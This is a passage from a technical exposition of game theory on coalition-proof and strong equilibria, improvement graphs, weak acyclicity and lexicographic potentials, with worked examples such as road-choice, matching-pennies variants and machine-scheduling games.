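Each of the three outcomes with positive payoffs is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who moves alone drops to 0. But players 1 and 2 both gain by moving from (U, L, A) to (D, R, A), players 1 and 3 by moving from there to (U, R, B), and players 2 and 3 by moving back to (U, L, A). Each of these deviations is self-enforcing, because neither mover can gain by a further move alone. The only other Nash equilibrium is (D, L, B), where everyone gets 0, and players 1 and 2 both gain by moving from it to (U, R, B).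 So there is no coalition-proof equilibrium in pure strategies.

Allowing players to randomise independently does not guarantee a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. In the three-player matching pennies of Moreno and Wooders, players 1 and 2 can profitably deviate together from every Nash equilibrium, and neither could then gain by deviating further alone. The game therefore has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, and the only stable agreement uses a shared coin toss.

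### Agreements with a mediator

Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk will also coordinate how they randomise. In their version of coalition-proofness, an agreement is a probability distribution over joint strategies. A mediator draws a joint strategy from it and tells each player privately what to play. A coalition can plan a deviation by having its members pass their recommendations, unread, to a new mediator, who reads them and issues different ones. The definition of a lasting deviation is unchanged.

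Allowing correlated agreements adds coalition-proof equilibria in some games and removes them in others. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market that has room for only one. Both get −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. When each firm enters with probability ½, both expect −½. This equilibrium is coalition-proof if the firms can only randomise independently, since the other two Nash equilibria are each worse for one firm. But the firms can announce their intentions first, keep to the announcements if they differ, and randomise as before if they match. Moreno and Wooders show how this can work as an equilibrium in which each firm expects −5/16. Both firms prefer this to −½, so the original equilibrium is no longer coalition-proof when correlated agreements are allowed.

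Whether an outcome is coalition-proof also depends on when players can plan their deviations. In Moreno and Wooders's version, they plan before hearing from the mediator, while in Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg's, they plan afterwards. Moreno and Wooders compare two stable agreements in the game of Chicken, one paying each player 5 on average and the other 5.25. Before the mediator draws the recommendations, both players prefer the second agreement, so the first fails. After the draw, a player who will get the top payoff of 7 by following the recommendation will not join any deviation, so the first agreement survives in Einy and Peleg's version.

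Moreno and Wooders also give a sufficient condition for existence. It involves deleting every strategy that some other strategy, possibly a randomised one, beats whatever the other players do, and repeating this in the remaining game until there is nothing left to delete. If one agreement that uses only the surviving strategies gives every player at least as high a payoff as any other such agreement, it is coalition-proof. This is because a joint deviation that involves a deleted strategy cannot last, since the player assigned that strategy would gain by replacing it. The condition also guarantees a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.

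In the two-road game, road *a* always costs a driver 1 less than road *b*, so the deletion leaves only the outcome in which every driver takes *a*. That outcome is coalition-proof, as is the remaining outcome in any game where the deletion leaves only one.

Without the condition, a coalition-proof agreement may not exist even with a mediator. Moreno and Wooders take a three-player game from Einy and Peleg in which the payoffs never add up to more than 5. Under any agreement, one player therefore expects at most 5/3. That player and one other can always make a joint move that guarantees them 2 and 3, whatever the third player does. Both gain, and the move lasts, so no agreement is coalition-proof.

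### Who may deviate again

The test for whether a deviation would last allows only members of the deviating group to move again. Xue shows that this ignores how other players would respond, using a game with two Nash equilibria, (U, L, A) with payoffs 2, 2, 1 and (D, R, B) with payoffs 1, 4, 1. Players 1 and 2 can leave (U, L, A) for (D, R, A), where they get 3 each and player 3 gets 0. Neither of them would move again, so (U, L, A) is not coalition-proof. But player 3 would then want to switch to B, which leads to (D, R, B) and cuts player 1's payoff to 1. If player 1 foresees this, she will refuse to join the deviation.

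The objection also applies to the standard three-player game. When players 1 and 2 switch from (A1, B1, C1) to A2 and B2, player 3's payoff falls from 10 to −5. If player 3 can respond by switching to C2, players 1 and 2 each get −1 instead of their original 0.

Whether player 3 can respond depends on what he knows. All players choose at once, so if the pair plan in private, player 3 plays C1 as agreed and the pair get 1 each. In Xue's description of the negotiation behind coalition-proofness, a deviating group leaves and never approaches the others again. The restriction on player 3 is therefore reasonable for secret deals, but much harder to defend if the talks are open and anyone can still change their mind.

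*Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Chakravorti and Kahn, 1991) starts from Ehud Kalai's remark that members of a deviating group could persuade outsiders to join them in a further deviation. These recruits do not know what the group had secretly agreed, and the defectors may lie to them. In Chakravorti and Kahn's solution, a recruit joins only if the proposal could never hurt the recruit without also hurting one of the defectors. The defectors' wish to defect is then evidence that they are telling the truth. The resulting set of equilibria contains every strong equilibrium. It neither contains nor is contained in the set of coalition-proof equilibria, and it too can be empty.

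Xue's alternative assumes that players negotiate openly. Any coalition may object to a proposed outcome, any other coalition may object to the result, and so on until nobody wants to continue. Players look ahead to where the objections will end. Because they cannot make binding contracts, the talks must end at a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is negotiation-proof if no coalition can start a chain of objections that leads to another negotiation-proof equilibrium that all the coalition's members prefer.

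Xue proves that if one Nash equilibrium is better for everyone than all the others, it is the only negotiation-proof one. In the standard three-player game, that equilibrium is (A1, B1, C1), which is not coalition-proof. Players 1 and 2 have no reason to leave it, because player 3 would respond and all three would eventually agree to return to it.

A strong equilibrium may not be negotiation-proof, though, because players look ahead. In another of Xue's games, players 1 and 2 leave a strong equilibrium that gives everyone 2 for an outcome that still gives them 2 but gives player 3 nothing. They do this because player 3 will then make a move that raises their payoffs to 3 and 4 and his own to only 1. Xue also defines a weaker version that exists in every finite game with a Nash equilibrium, but several outcomes may satisfy it. In the game where deviations by the three pairs form a cycle, all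 three outcomes with positive payoffs qualify.

Ambrus is more worried about existence, because whether an outcome is coalition-proof depends on which outcomes are coalition-proof in smaller games. He constructs a game whose only coalition-proof equilibrium is in a part of the game that all three players would like to leave. This equilibrium survives because the part they prefer has no coalition-proof equilibrium, so no deviation to it would last.

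In his alternative, coalitional rationalizability, players need only agree to avoid certain strategies, not settle on an exact outcome. A group makes such an agreement when, for any given belief about outsiders, each member expects to do better by keeping to it than by playing any strategy it excludes. The procedure repeats until no group can exclude any more strategies. In a finite game, some strategies always remain, including those of every strong equilibrium.

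In one of Ambrus's examples, three players vote secretly on how to divide a dollar, and a division takes effect if at least two vote for it. Each player receives an extra $100 if all the votes are for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter. There is no coalition-proof equilibrium, because the players cannot agree on how to divide the remaining quarter. Yet they have a common interest in voting for divisions that give everyone at least a quarter, and Ambrus's procedure keeps exactly those votes.

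In the standard three-player game, the procedure leads to (A2, B2, C2). Players 1 and 2 can agree to avoid A1 and B1, since each gains 1 by doing so whatever they believe about player 3. Player 3 then chooses C2. Ambrus assumes that players choose in secret, so player 3 cannot make his choice depend on what the pair do. In Xue's open talks he can, which is why the two approaches lead to opposite predictions.

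When players meet repeatedly, outsiders can respond in later rounds to a deal they did not expect. Ali and Liu (2026), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, let groups make deals for one round at a time. They find that as players become very patient, the possible equilibrium payoffs are the same whether or not a group's deviation must withstand further deviations by its own members.

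## Drawing the improvement graph and reading it

Testing an outcome shows whether some group would leave it, but not where the group would go or whether the moves would ever stop. In a finite game, one with finitely many players and strategies, we can see this by drawing a graph. The improvement graph has a point for each joint strategy and an arrow from *s* to *t* whenever a single player has a profitable deviation from *s* to *t*. The coalitional improvement graph has the same points, with an arrow for every profitable deviation by a coalition of any size, so it contains all the arrows of the improvement graph and usually more.

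An arrow between two joint strategies represents a deviation by the players whose choices differ, all of whom must gain. These players cannot also gain by moving back, so each pair of joint strategies has at most one arrow, and a game with *N* joint strategies has at most *N*(*N* − 1)/2 coalitional arrows. A game with two players and three strategies each has nine joint strategies and at most 36 arrows, of which at most 18 are single-player deviations.

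A sink is a point that no arrow leaves. The sinks of the improvement graph are the Nash equilibria, and the sinks of the coalitional graph are the strong equilibria.

### Four properties and what follows from them

Each graph gives a strong property and a weak one.

- A game has the finite improvement property (FIP) if every improvement path ends. In a finite game, this means that the improvement graph has no cycle, because a path that never ends must return to a point it has already visited.
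- A game is weakly acyclic if at least one improvement path from every point ends.
- A game has the coalitional finite improvement property (c-FIP) if every c-improvement path ends, so that the coalitional graph has no cycle.
- A game is c-weakly acyclic if at least one c-improvement path from every point ends.

The c-FIP implies the FIP, because an endless sequence of moves by single players is also an endless sequence of moves by coalitions. The c-FIP also implies c-weak acyclicity, because if all paths end, then at least one path from each point ends. The FIP implies weak acyclicity for the same reason.

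Both coalitional properties guarantee a strong equilibrium, because a c-improvement path can only end at a sink of the coalitional graph. The FIP and weak acyclicity guarantee only a Nash equilibrium.

Neither weak acyclicity nor c-weak acyclicity implies the other. The extra arrows for coalitional moves can let play escape from a loop in which single players are stuck, but they can also lead away from a Nash equilibrium at which single players would have stopped.

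### Small games that break the converses

The two-road game, where road *a* gets worse and road *b* gets better with use, is a congestion game and so has the FIP. Single-player improvements lead from (*b*, *b*) through either split outcome to (*a*, *a*), where both players gain by moving back to (*b*, *b*) together. Every outcome therefore lies on a cycle in the coalitional graph, so the graph has no sink and the game is not even c-weakly acyclic.

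The three-player game in which players 1 and 2 always want to match behaves in the same way. If they start mismatched, one of them moves to match the other, player 3 then moves at most once, and no single player wants to move again. Group moves go round a loop of three steps, with the movers written above each arrow:

$$(A2,B2,C2)\xrightarrow{\;1,\,2,\,3\;}(A1,B1,C1)\xrightarrow{\;1,\,2\;}(A2,B2,C1)\xrightarrow{\;3\;}(A2,B2,C2)$$

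Player 1's payoff goes from −1 to 0, then to 1, and back to −1 when player 3 moves. No coalition has any other profitable deviation at these three points, so play that enters the loop never leaves it.

A loop is less serious when players can leave it and reach a strong equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers also have a road *c*, which costs 4 for a driver alone and 0 for each driver if both use it. This is still a congestion game, so it has the FIP, and the old loop still exists. But from (*a*, *a*) the drivers can move together to *c*, where neither can do better. The game is c-weakly acyclic but does not have the c-FIP.

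Coalitions can also help where single players are stuck. Add a third option E to matching pennies:

| Player 1 | Player 2: H | Player 2: T | Player 2: E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −2, −2 |
| T | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| E | −2, −2 | −2, −2 | *x*, *x* |

When both players show coins, the loser wants to turn their coin over, and neither player wants to switch to E alone. Improving moves by single players therefore cycle through the four coin outcomes forever, whatever the value of *x*, so the game is not weakly acyclic.

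If *x* = 2, both players gain by moving together to (E, E) from any coin outcome, and (E, E) is a strong equilibrium. From an outcome where only one player chooses E, the other gains by switching to E. So the game is c-weakly acyclic, although it is not weakly acyclic and does not have the c-FIP.

If *x* = 0, (E, E) is still a strong equilibrium, because any joint move to the coins would leave one player with −1. But the winner at a coin outcome has 1 and will not give it up for 0. The two players also cannot both gain by moving to another coin outcome, because their payoffs there always add up to zero. Group moves therefore never leave the coin outcomes, so the game has a strong equilibrium but is not c-weakly acyclic. This changes when *x* exceeds 1. If *x* lies between −2 and −1, (E, E) is a Nash equilibrium but no longer strong, because even the loser at a coin outcome gets more than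 *x*.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, use a version of this game that is weakly acyclic without having the FIP. Choosing E always gives −0.5, and showing a coin to an opponent who has chosen E gives −1. The loser at a coin outcome can now go from −1 to −0.5 by choosing E, and the other player can then gain the same amount by also choosing E. The players can still turn coins forever, but they can also stop at (E, E), which is a strong equilibrium. In another of their games, both players get −1 if either chooses E, so the loser gains nothing by switching to it. (E, E) is still the only Nash equilibrium, but no profitable deviation leads to it.

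The table also includes, for comparison, the earlier game in which both roads cost less when shared.

| Game | FIP | Weakly acyclic | c-FIP | c-weakly acyclic | Strong equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two roads, both cheaper when shared | yes | yes | yes | yes | both on *a* |
| Two-road game | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| Three-player game | yes | yes | no | no | none |
| Two-road game with road *c* | yes | yes | no | yes | both on *c* |
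| Pennies with E, *x* = 2 | no | no | no | yes | (E, E) |
| Pennies with E, *x* = 0 | no | no | no | no | (E, E) |
| Pennies where E always pays −0.5 | no | yes | no | yes | (E, E) |

### The component test

For a finite game there is a mechanical way to fill in such a table. Divide the graph into its strongly connected components, which are the largest sets of points that can all reach one another along arrows. A point that lies on no cycle is a component by itself. Call a component closed if no arrow leaves it. Then:

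- a game has the FIP exactly when every component of its improvement graph is a single point;
- a game is weakly acyclic exactly when every closed component of its improvement graph is a single point.

The same two statements about the coalitional graph give the c-FIP and c-weak acyclicity.

To prove the statement about weak acyclicity, suppose first that every closed component is a single point. From any point in a component that is not closed, a path can reach a point with an arrow that leaves the component, and follow that arrow. The path can never return to a component it has left, since the two would then form one component. There are finitely many components, so repeating this step leads to a closed one, which is a single point without outgoing arrows and hence an equilibrium. Conversely, suppose that some closed component has at least two points. Each of its points has an outgoing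 arrow, so none is an equilibrium, and a path that starts in the component can never leave it.

In the pennies game, the four coin outcomes form one component, and each of the other five outcomes is a component by itself. The improvement graph has two closed components, the coin component and (E, E). In the coalitional graph with *x* = 2, arrows lead from the coin outcomes to (E, E), so only (E, E) is closed. With *x* = 0 those arrows are missing, so the coin component is closed, as it is in the improvement graph.

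Every finite graph has at least one closed component, so a finite game without a strong equilibrium has a set of outcomes within which group moves can cycle but which they never leave. Avrachenkov and Singh (2015), in *Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, call such a set a closed cycle and prove that every finite game has a strong equilibrium or a closed cycle. They call a game without closed cycles "acyclic", which corresponds to c-weakly acyclic here, whereas most other writers use "acyclic" for games without any cycles.

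The test takes few steps relative to the size of the graph, but the graph has a point for every joint strategy and may be enormous. Many large games have a short description, such as a road map with its costs, but deciding weak acyclicity from that description is also hard. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, point to a result of Vahab Mirrokni and Alexander Skopalik that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory. Fabrikant and colleagues also note that there is little hope even of a short proof that others could check quickly. For large games we therefore need theorems about whole classes of games.

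### Random improving play

Weak acyclicity guarantees that a route to equilibrium exists. Players who look only one step ahead do not know the route, but they will still reach equilibrium if they move at random. Avrachenkov and Singh study a process in which one coalition at a time gets a chance to move, and every coalition has a positive probability of being chosen. If the chosen coalition has profitable deviations, it makes one of them, each with positive probability. Otherwise nothing changes.

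Suppose the game is c-weakly acyclic. Let *m* be the largest number of steps that any point needs to reach a strong equilibrium by its shortest route, and let *q* be the smallest probability of any arrow. Wherever play stands, it reaches a strong equilibrium within the next *m* steps with probability at least $q^m$, and once there it stays. The probability that play is still wandering after *r* rounds of *m* steps is therefore at most

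$$(1-q^m)^r,$$

which tends to zero as *r* grows. So play reaches a strong equilibrium with probability one. If the game is not c-weakly acyclic, play that starts in a closed component with several points never reaches one. The same argument works for single players and Nash equilibria.

In the pennies game with *x* = 2, suppose that at each step player 1, player 2 or the pair gets the chance to move, each with probability one third. From any coin outcome, play ends as soon as the pair's turn comes. This takes three steps on average, and the probability of still turning coins after ten steps is (2/3)¹⁰, or just under 2%. In the version where E always pays −0.5, suppose instead that only single players move and all available arrows are equally likely. At a coin outcome, the loser chooses E half the time. The next move is then equally likely to be the other player also choosing E or the first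 player going back to a coin. From a coin outcome, play takes six moves on average.

With *x* = 0, where play ends depends on where it starts. Play that starts at a coin outcome stays among the coin outcomes. Each outcome with a lone E has five coalitional arrows, one to (E, E) and four to coin outcomes. If all arrows are equally likely and play starts at one of the nine outcomes at random, it reaches the strong equilibrium (E, E) with probability 1/9 + 4/9 × 1/5 = 1/5.

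Rare mistakes do not rule out such a loop in the coalitional process. Avrachenkov and Singh let the chosen coalition, with a small probability, make a move that does not benefit all its members. As that probability goes to zero, the outcomes that keep a positive share of the time are all the strong equilibria and all the outcomes in closed cycles. The coalition of all players can reach any outcome by a single mistake, so no stable set is harder to leave than another. In Young's model, by contrast, players err separately and equilibria differ in how many simultaneous errors it takes to upset them, so rare mistakes can select one equilibrium over another.

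Young's convergence result also differs from the argument above in that his players move to best replies and several can move at once. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2023) describes the version he published in 2004. In each period, each player switches to a best reply to the last period's choices with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats their last choice. If best replies alone can lead from every point in a game to a pure Nash equilibrium, then with probability one this process reaches such an equilibrium and stays there.

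The chance of not moving is essential. If two people who want to match colours start on different ones and always respond at the same time, they swap colours forever. If each sometimes stays put, sooner or later one moves while the other stays, and their colours match.

Restricting players to best replies can also keep them from reaching an equilibrium. In the game where E always gives a payoff of −0.5, the loser's best reply is to turn the coin over, for a payoff of 1. Young's players would therefore turn coins forever, even though the game is weakly acyclic, because the path to equilibrium begins with a reply that is better but not best.

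Deciding only whose turn it is would not help in that game either, because at each coin outcome only the loser wants to move. In other games, a rule for turns is enough. *A Classification of Weakly Acyclic Games* (Apt and Simon, 2012) calls such a rule a scheduler. In one of its games, player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L, C or R. When player 2 chooses L or C, the winner gets 1 and the loser 0, as in matching pennies. Player 1 wins at (T, L) and (B, C), and player 2 wins at (T, C) and (B, L). When player 2 chooses R, both get 0, except that player 2 gets 2 at (T, R).

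Play can loop through (T, L), (T, C), (B, C) and (B, L). But at (T, C) both players want to move. If player 2 always goes first, she moves to R, and play ends at (T, R). The players don't have to cooperate with the scheduler except by making some profitable deviation.

### Weak potentials

The component test requires the whole graph, but a suitable function can prove weak acyclicity without it. An ordinary potential in payoff games rises along every arrow. Milchtaich defines a weak potential, which must rise along at least one arrow from each non-equilibrium point. He proves that a finite game is weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential.

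In one direction, start at any point and always follow an arrow along which the function rises. No point can repeat, so the path ends, and it can only end at an equilibrium. In the other direction, suppose the game is weakly acyclic and define

$$P(s) = -(\text{number of steps on the shortest path from } s \text{ to an equilibrium}).$$

Moving to the next profile on a shortest path to an equilibrium raises *P* by 1. If the game has no cycles, using the longest path instead of the shortest gives an ordinary potential. The proof uses only the graph's arrows, so it also works on the coalitional graph, where a game is c-weakly acyclic exactly when it has a weak potential.

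In the game where E always gives a payoff of −0.5, the number of players choosing E is a weak potential. It is 0 at the coin outcomes, 1 when only one player chooses E, and 2 at (E, E). At every outcome except (E, E), some player gains by switching to E. The number is not an ordinary potential, because a player who is alone on E can also gain by switching back to a coin strategy.

Fabrikant and colleagues give an example from internet routing. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 send traffic to a destination *d*. Each can send it directly or pass it to a neighbour (node 1 to node 3, node 3 to node 2, and node 2 to node 1). Passing it the other way never benefits a node. Every node most prefers a route through both other nodes, then the direct route, then a route through one other node, and last a loop in which the traffic never arrives.

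Suppose nodes 1 and 2 send directly and node 3 passes its traffic to node 2. Node 1 now gains by passing its traffic to node 3, which gives it the long route 1–3–2–*d*. Node 3 prefers the direct route to 3–2–*d*, so it switches to sending directly. Node 2 can then gain by going through node 1, and so on. After six moves, the nodes are back at their original choices.

The number of nodes that send directly is a weak potential here. If one or two nodes send indirectly, one of them has a route through just one other node and gains by sending directly. If all three send indirectly, the traffic circles, and any of them gains by switching. So some move always raises the count until all three nodes send directly, which is the only Nash equilibrium. Milchtaich draws a three-player game with the same pattern of arrows on the corners of a cube.

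### One equilibrium in every subgame

Fabrikant and colleagues prove that if every subgame has exactly one pure Nash equilibrium, the game is weakly acyclic, even when players move only to best replies. A subgame here is the game that remains after deleting some of the players' strategies. The routing game also meets this condition, so we can establish that it is weakly acyclic without searching for a function.

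The argument is easiest to follow when players may make any profitable move. Suppose the claim is false and take the smallest game *G* for which it fails. Let *e* be its equilibrium and *s* a starting point from which no path reaches *e*. Let *R* be the set of outcomes reachable from *s*, and let *G′* be the subgame that keeps only the strategies that occur in *R*.

If *G′* lacks some strategy in *e*, it is smaller than *G*, so the claim holds for *G′* and a path leads from *s* to its equilibrium *f*. Since *f* is not *e*, some player gains by leaving *f* in *G*. But the outcome of that move is also in *R*, so the player's new strategy is available in *G′*, which contradicts *f* being an equilibrium of *G′*.

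If *G′* contains all the strategies in *e*, let *j* be a player who has at least two strategies in *G*. Some outcome in *R* has *j* playing the strategy from *e*. Fixing that strategy for *j* gives a subgame that is smaller than *G* and has *e* as its only equilibrium, so a path leads from that outcome to *e* without *j* moving. Hence a path leads from *s* to *e*, which contradicts the choice of *s*.

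The condition concerns only single moves. In the two-road game, *a* is always the better road for a driver acting alone, so every subgame has exactly one Nash equilibrium, yet coalitional moves never end. The proof carries over if we replace Nash equilibria with strong equilibria and single moves with coalitional moves. A game in which every subgame has exactly one strong equilibrium is therefore c-weakly acyclic. Milchtaich's cube meets this stricter condition, but the two-road game does not.

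Tetsuo Yamamori and Satoru Takahashi proved that a two-player game is weakly acyclic if every subgame has at least one Nash equilibrium. This condition is not enough with three players. They found a three-player game with three strategies each in which every subgame has an equilibrium, but best replies can lead to a region from which no equilibrium can be reached. The uniqueness condition is also not necessary, since the game where E always gives a payoff of −0.5 is weakly acyclic but has no equilibrium once we delete E.

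Apt and Simon give another sufficient condition. A game is weakly acyclic if one joint strategy is left after deleting every strategy that is not a best reply to any choice of the others, and repeating this in the remaining game until nothing more can be deleted. One example is a contest in which players name numbers from 1 to 100 and those closest to two thirds of the average share a prize.

### How common the properties are

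Johnston and colleagues ask how common these properties are among generic games, in which no player is ever indifferent between two of their own strategies. They count all possible rankings of outcomes equally.

The FIP is extremely rare in large games with random payoffs. If the choices of all players but two are fixed, and those two have two strategies each, the four remaining outcomes form a square. The arrow on each side is equally likely to point either way. All four arrows run in the same direction around the square in 2 of 16 cases, so the square is a loop with probability 1/8, and a single loop rules out the FIP. In a game with ten players who have two strategies each, there are 256 separate squares for players 1 and 2 alone. The probability that none of them is a loop is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

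Weak acyclicity, by contrast, is typical. About 63% of large generic games have a pure Nash equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues prove that when there are many players relative to the number of strategies, nearly all of these games are "connected", meaning that best replies can lead from every non-equilibrium outcome to every equilibrium. A connected game is therefore weakly acyclic. When each player has two strategies, about half the arrows at a typical outcome point in and half point out. With many players, this is enough to join nearly all outcomes into one giant component, from which paths lead to the equilibria.

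This limits an impossibility result of Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, who showed that no rule by which players use only their own preferences and the last period's play can lead to a pure Nash equilibrium in every game that has one. Their proof uses a loop where exactly one player wants to move at each point. The others stay put because they cannot tell the point from an equilibrium, where the rule must keep them still. Young's process nevertheless succeeds in all but a vanishing share of large games, though Johnston and colleagues do not estimate how long the process takes.

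The result is slightly weaker if the number of players is fixed and the number of strategies grows. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) finds that, among games with an equilibrium, about 1.3% of three-player games and 0.002% of four-player games are not connected in the limit. Even fewer are not weakly acyclic, because a game with one equilibrium that is hard to reach may have another that is easy to reach. For three players, the paper's formulas imply that about 0.5% are not weakly acyclic.

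Two-player games are the exception. Among those with an equilibrium, the share that are weakly acyclic tends to zero as the number of strategies grows if players move only to best replies, but to one if they may make any profitable move. After one player moves to a best reply, only the other has a reason to move, and that player has just one best reply. Play then follows a single path, and with many strategies some of these paths almost certainly end in loops.

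These shares describe games drawn at random from all games. They carry over to any class that makes up a fixed positive share of all games, but potential games are a vanishing share, so the figures give no information about them or about similarly rare classes.

Nor do the figures extend to coalitions. Draw every payoff independently in a game where each player has two strategies, and consider an outcome that happens to be a Nash equilibrium. A player's payoff there is the better of two draws, so a fresh draw beats it with probability 1/3 on average. A coalition of *m* players has one joint move in which all of them switch, and all of them gain with average probability $(1/3)^m$. Adding this up over all coalitions of two or more players gives the average number of profitable group moves:

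$$\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\right)^n - 1 - \tfrac{n}{3}.$$

The expected number of profitable coalitional moves from a Nash equilibrium is 1/9 with two players, so most Nash equilibria are strong. It is about 13 with ten players and about 308 with twenty. An outcome has no such moves only if nearly every player's payoff is close to the top of its range, and the probability of this falls faster than the number of outcomes grows. Among large random games with a Nash equilibrium, then, almost all are weakly acyclic, but almost none has a strong equilibrium or is c-weakly acyclic.

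## Proving that every coalitional improvement path ends

The usual way to prove that every coalitional improvement path ends, without drawing the coalitional improvement graph, is to find a c-potential. This is a function on joint strategies that changes in the same direction whenever any coalition makes a profitable deviation.

### A c-potential exists exactly when all paths end

A finite game with a c-potential has the c-FIP, because no outcome can occur twice on a path and the game has finitely many outcomes.

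The converse also holds, and Apt and colleagues prove it by counting routes. Suppose the coalitional graph has no cycle. For each outcome *s*, let *P*(*s*) be the number of routes along arrows that end at *s*, including the route consisting of *s* alone. This number is finite because no route can visit an outcome twice. If a coalition can profitably deviate from *s* to *t*, every route to *s* extends to a route to *t*, and the route consisting of *t* alone is one more. So *P*(*t*) is at least *P*(*s*) + 1, and *P* rises at every profitable deviation.

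In the earlier game with two roads that both cost less when shared, no arrow leads to either split outcome, so each has only the route that starts there. The outcome with both drivers on *b* can be reached from each split, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 routes. The outcome with both drivers on *a* can be reached from each split and from both on *b*, which gives 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. Every profitable deviation leads to an outcome with more routes.

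This is an impractical way to prove the c-FIP, since computing *P* requires the graph. The theorem is useful because it means that if a search for a c-potential fails, either the game lacks the c-FIP or we have not found a c-potential that exists.

A c-potential must meet much weaker conditions than an exact potential. It has to change in the right direction at every profitable move, but the change can be of any size, and it can change in any way at moves that are not profitable. Its values can come from any set with a consistent order, not just the numbers, and lists of numbers are especially convenient.

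### Comparing lists of costs

Sorted lexicographic order ranks two lists of the same length by the first position where they differ, after each list is sorted from its largest entry to its smallest. The list with the smaller entry at that position is smaller. For example, (5, 4, 4) is smaller than (5, 5, 2) because the first entries tie and the second entries are 4 and 5. The last entries don't affect this comparison.

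Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2009), in *Strong Nash Equilibria in Games with the Lexicographical Improvement Property*, built a general method on this order. A game has the lexicographical improvement property (LIP) if we can assign each outcome a list of non-negative numbers that gets smaller, in the sorted order, at every profitable deviation by every coalition. The lists must all have the same length *q*. For a finite game, Harks and colleagues prove that five statements are equivalent:

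1. The game has the c-FIP, which they call the strong finite improvement property.
2. The coalitional improvement graph has no cycle.
3. The game has a c-potential whose values are numbers.
4. The game has the LIP.
5. For some list $\phi(s)$ and some power $M$, the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{q} \phi_i(s)^M$ falls at every profitable deviation by every coalition.

Most of the steps are short. The component test already links the first two statements, and counting routes gives a numerical c-potential. If we reverse its sign and add a constant to make it non-negative, we can treat it as a list of length one, so the game has the LIP. A sum that falls at every profitable deviation is a c-potential, so the game has the c-FIP.

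The remaining step turns lists into single numbers. Adding up the entries does not work, because many small increases can outweigh one decrease near the top of the list. Raising the entries to a high power first makes the large ones dominate:

| Power | Sum for (5, 5, 2) | Sum for (5, 4, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 54 | 57 |
| 3 | 258 | 253 |

For the general proof, let *a* be the sorted list before a deviation and *b* the sorted list after it, and let *m* be the first position where they differ, so that $a_m > b_m$. The entries before position *m* cancel. From position *m* onwards, *b* has at most *q* entries, and none exceeds $b_m$. Therefore

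$$\sum_i a_i^M - \sum_i b_i^M \;\ge\; a_m^M - q\, b_m^M.$$

If $b_m$ is zero, the right-hand side is positive. Otherwise, it is positive when $(a_m/b_m)^M$ exceeds *q*, which happens for every large enough *M* because $a_m/b_m$ is greater than 1. A finite game has finitely many profitable deviations, so one *M* works for all of them.

*M* is large enough if it exceeds $\ln(q)$ times the largest entry, divided by the smallest gap between two different entries. For lists of three whole numbers from 0 to 5, this threshold is about 5.49, so sixth powers always work. However, they give a poor estimate of how long play can last. The sum of sixth powers can reach 46,875, which would allow that many steps, but there are only 56 such sorted lists, so no path has more than 55 steps.

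Because the five statements are equivalent, the LIP covers no more finite games than numerical c-potentials do. Its advantage is that a suitable list is often easy to guess. The natural first guess is the list of the players' own costs.

### Jobs on machines

Suppose three jobs of sizes 3, 2 and 2 each choose one of two identical machines, and a job's cost is the total size of the jobs on its machine. Apart from swapping the machines or the two small jobs, there are three outcomes:

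| Arrangement | Cost to the job of size 3 | Costs to the jobs of size 2 | Sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one machine | 7 | 7, 7 | (7, 7, 7) |
| One small job alone | 5 | 5, 2 | (5, 5, 2) |
| Large job alone | 3 | 4, 4 | (4, 4, 3) |

If all three jobs share a machine, the large job can leave, and the list falls from (7, 7, 7) to (4, 4, 3) in one move. If a small job leaves instead, the list becomes (5, 5, 2). The other small job then follows, which cuts its own cost from 5 to 4 but raises the first small job's cost from 2 to 4. The list still falls, because the first small job's new cost is below the mover's old cost of 5. Every group move leads to a lower row of the table, and the last arrangement is a strong equilibrium.

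Nir Andelman, Michal Feldman and Yishay Mansour had already used this argument to show that such scheduling games have strong equilibria, even when a job's size depends on the machine. Harks and colleagues extended the argument to a much larger class of games.

### Paying only for the worst resource

In a bottleneck congestion game, players choose sets of resources, as in an ordinary congestion game, but a player's cost is the highest cost of any resource in the chosen set, not the sum of the costs. This suits data networks, where the slowest link on a route largely determines the speed of a connection.

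In *Strong equilibria in games with the lexicographical improvement property*, Harks, Klimm and Möhring (2012) assume only that a resource's cost is non-negative, depends only on who uses it, and never falls when more players join. They prove that the sorted list of players' costs then decreases lexicographically whenever a coalition makes a profitable deviation.

Let *c* be the highest cost that any member of the deviating coalition had before the move. Every member's cost falls, so it is now less than *c*. Suppose an outsider's cost has risen, and consider the resource that now determines it. This resource's cost exceeds the outsider's old cost, so at least one member of the coalition must have joined it. A player's cost is that of the worst resource they use, so that member's new cost is at least the outsider's. The outsider's new cost is therefore also less than *c*.

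So any player who still has a cost of *c* or more after the move is an outsider whose cost has not risen. The coalition member whose cost was *c* now has a cost below *c*. The part of the sorted list at or above *c* has therefore lost an entry, and none of its other entries has grown, so the list is smaller.

All bottleneck congestion games therefore have the c-FIP, whatever sets of resources the players may choose. The proof requires the outsider's cost to be no higher than that of the member who joined the resource. With summed costs, an outsider may share different resources with several members and have a higher cost than any of them. The two-road game fails for a different reason, which is that the cost of road *b* falls when a second driver joins. Its worst and summed costs are the same because each driver uses only one road.

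The theorem also covers wireless devices that choose base stations, because a resource's cost may depend on which players use it, not just how many. Two devices at the same station interfere with each other by an amount specific to that pair, and each device's cost is the total interference at its station.

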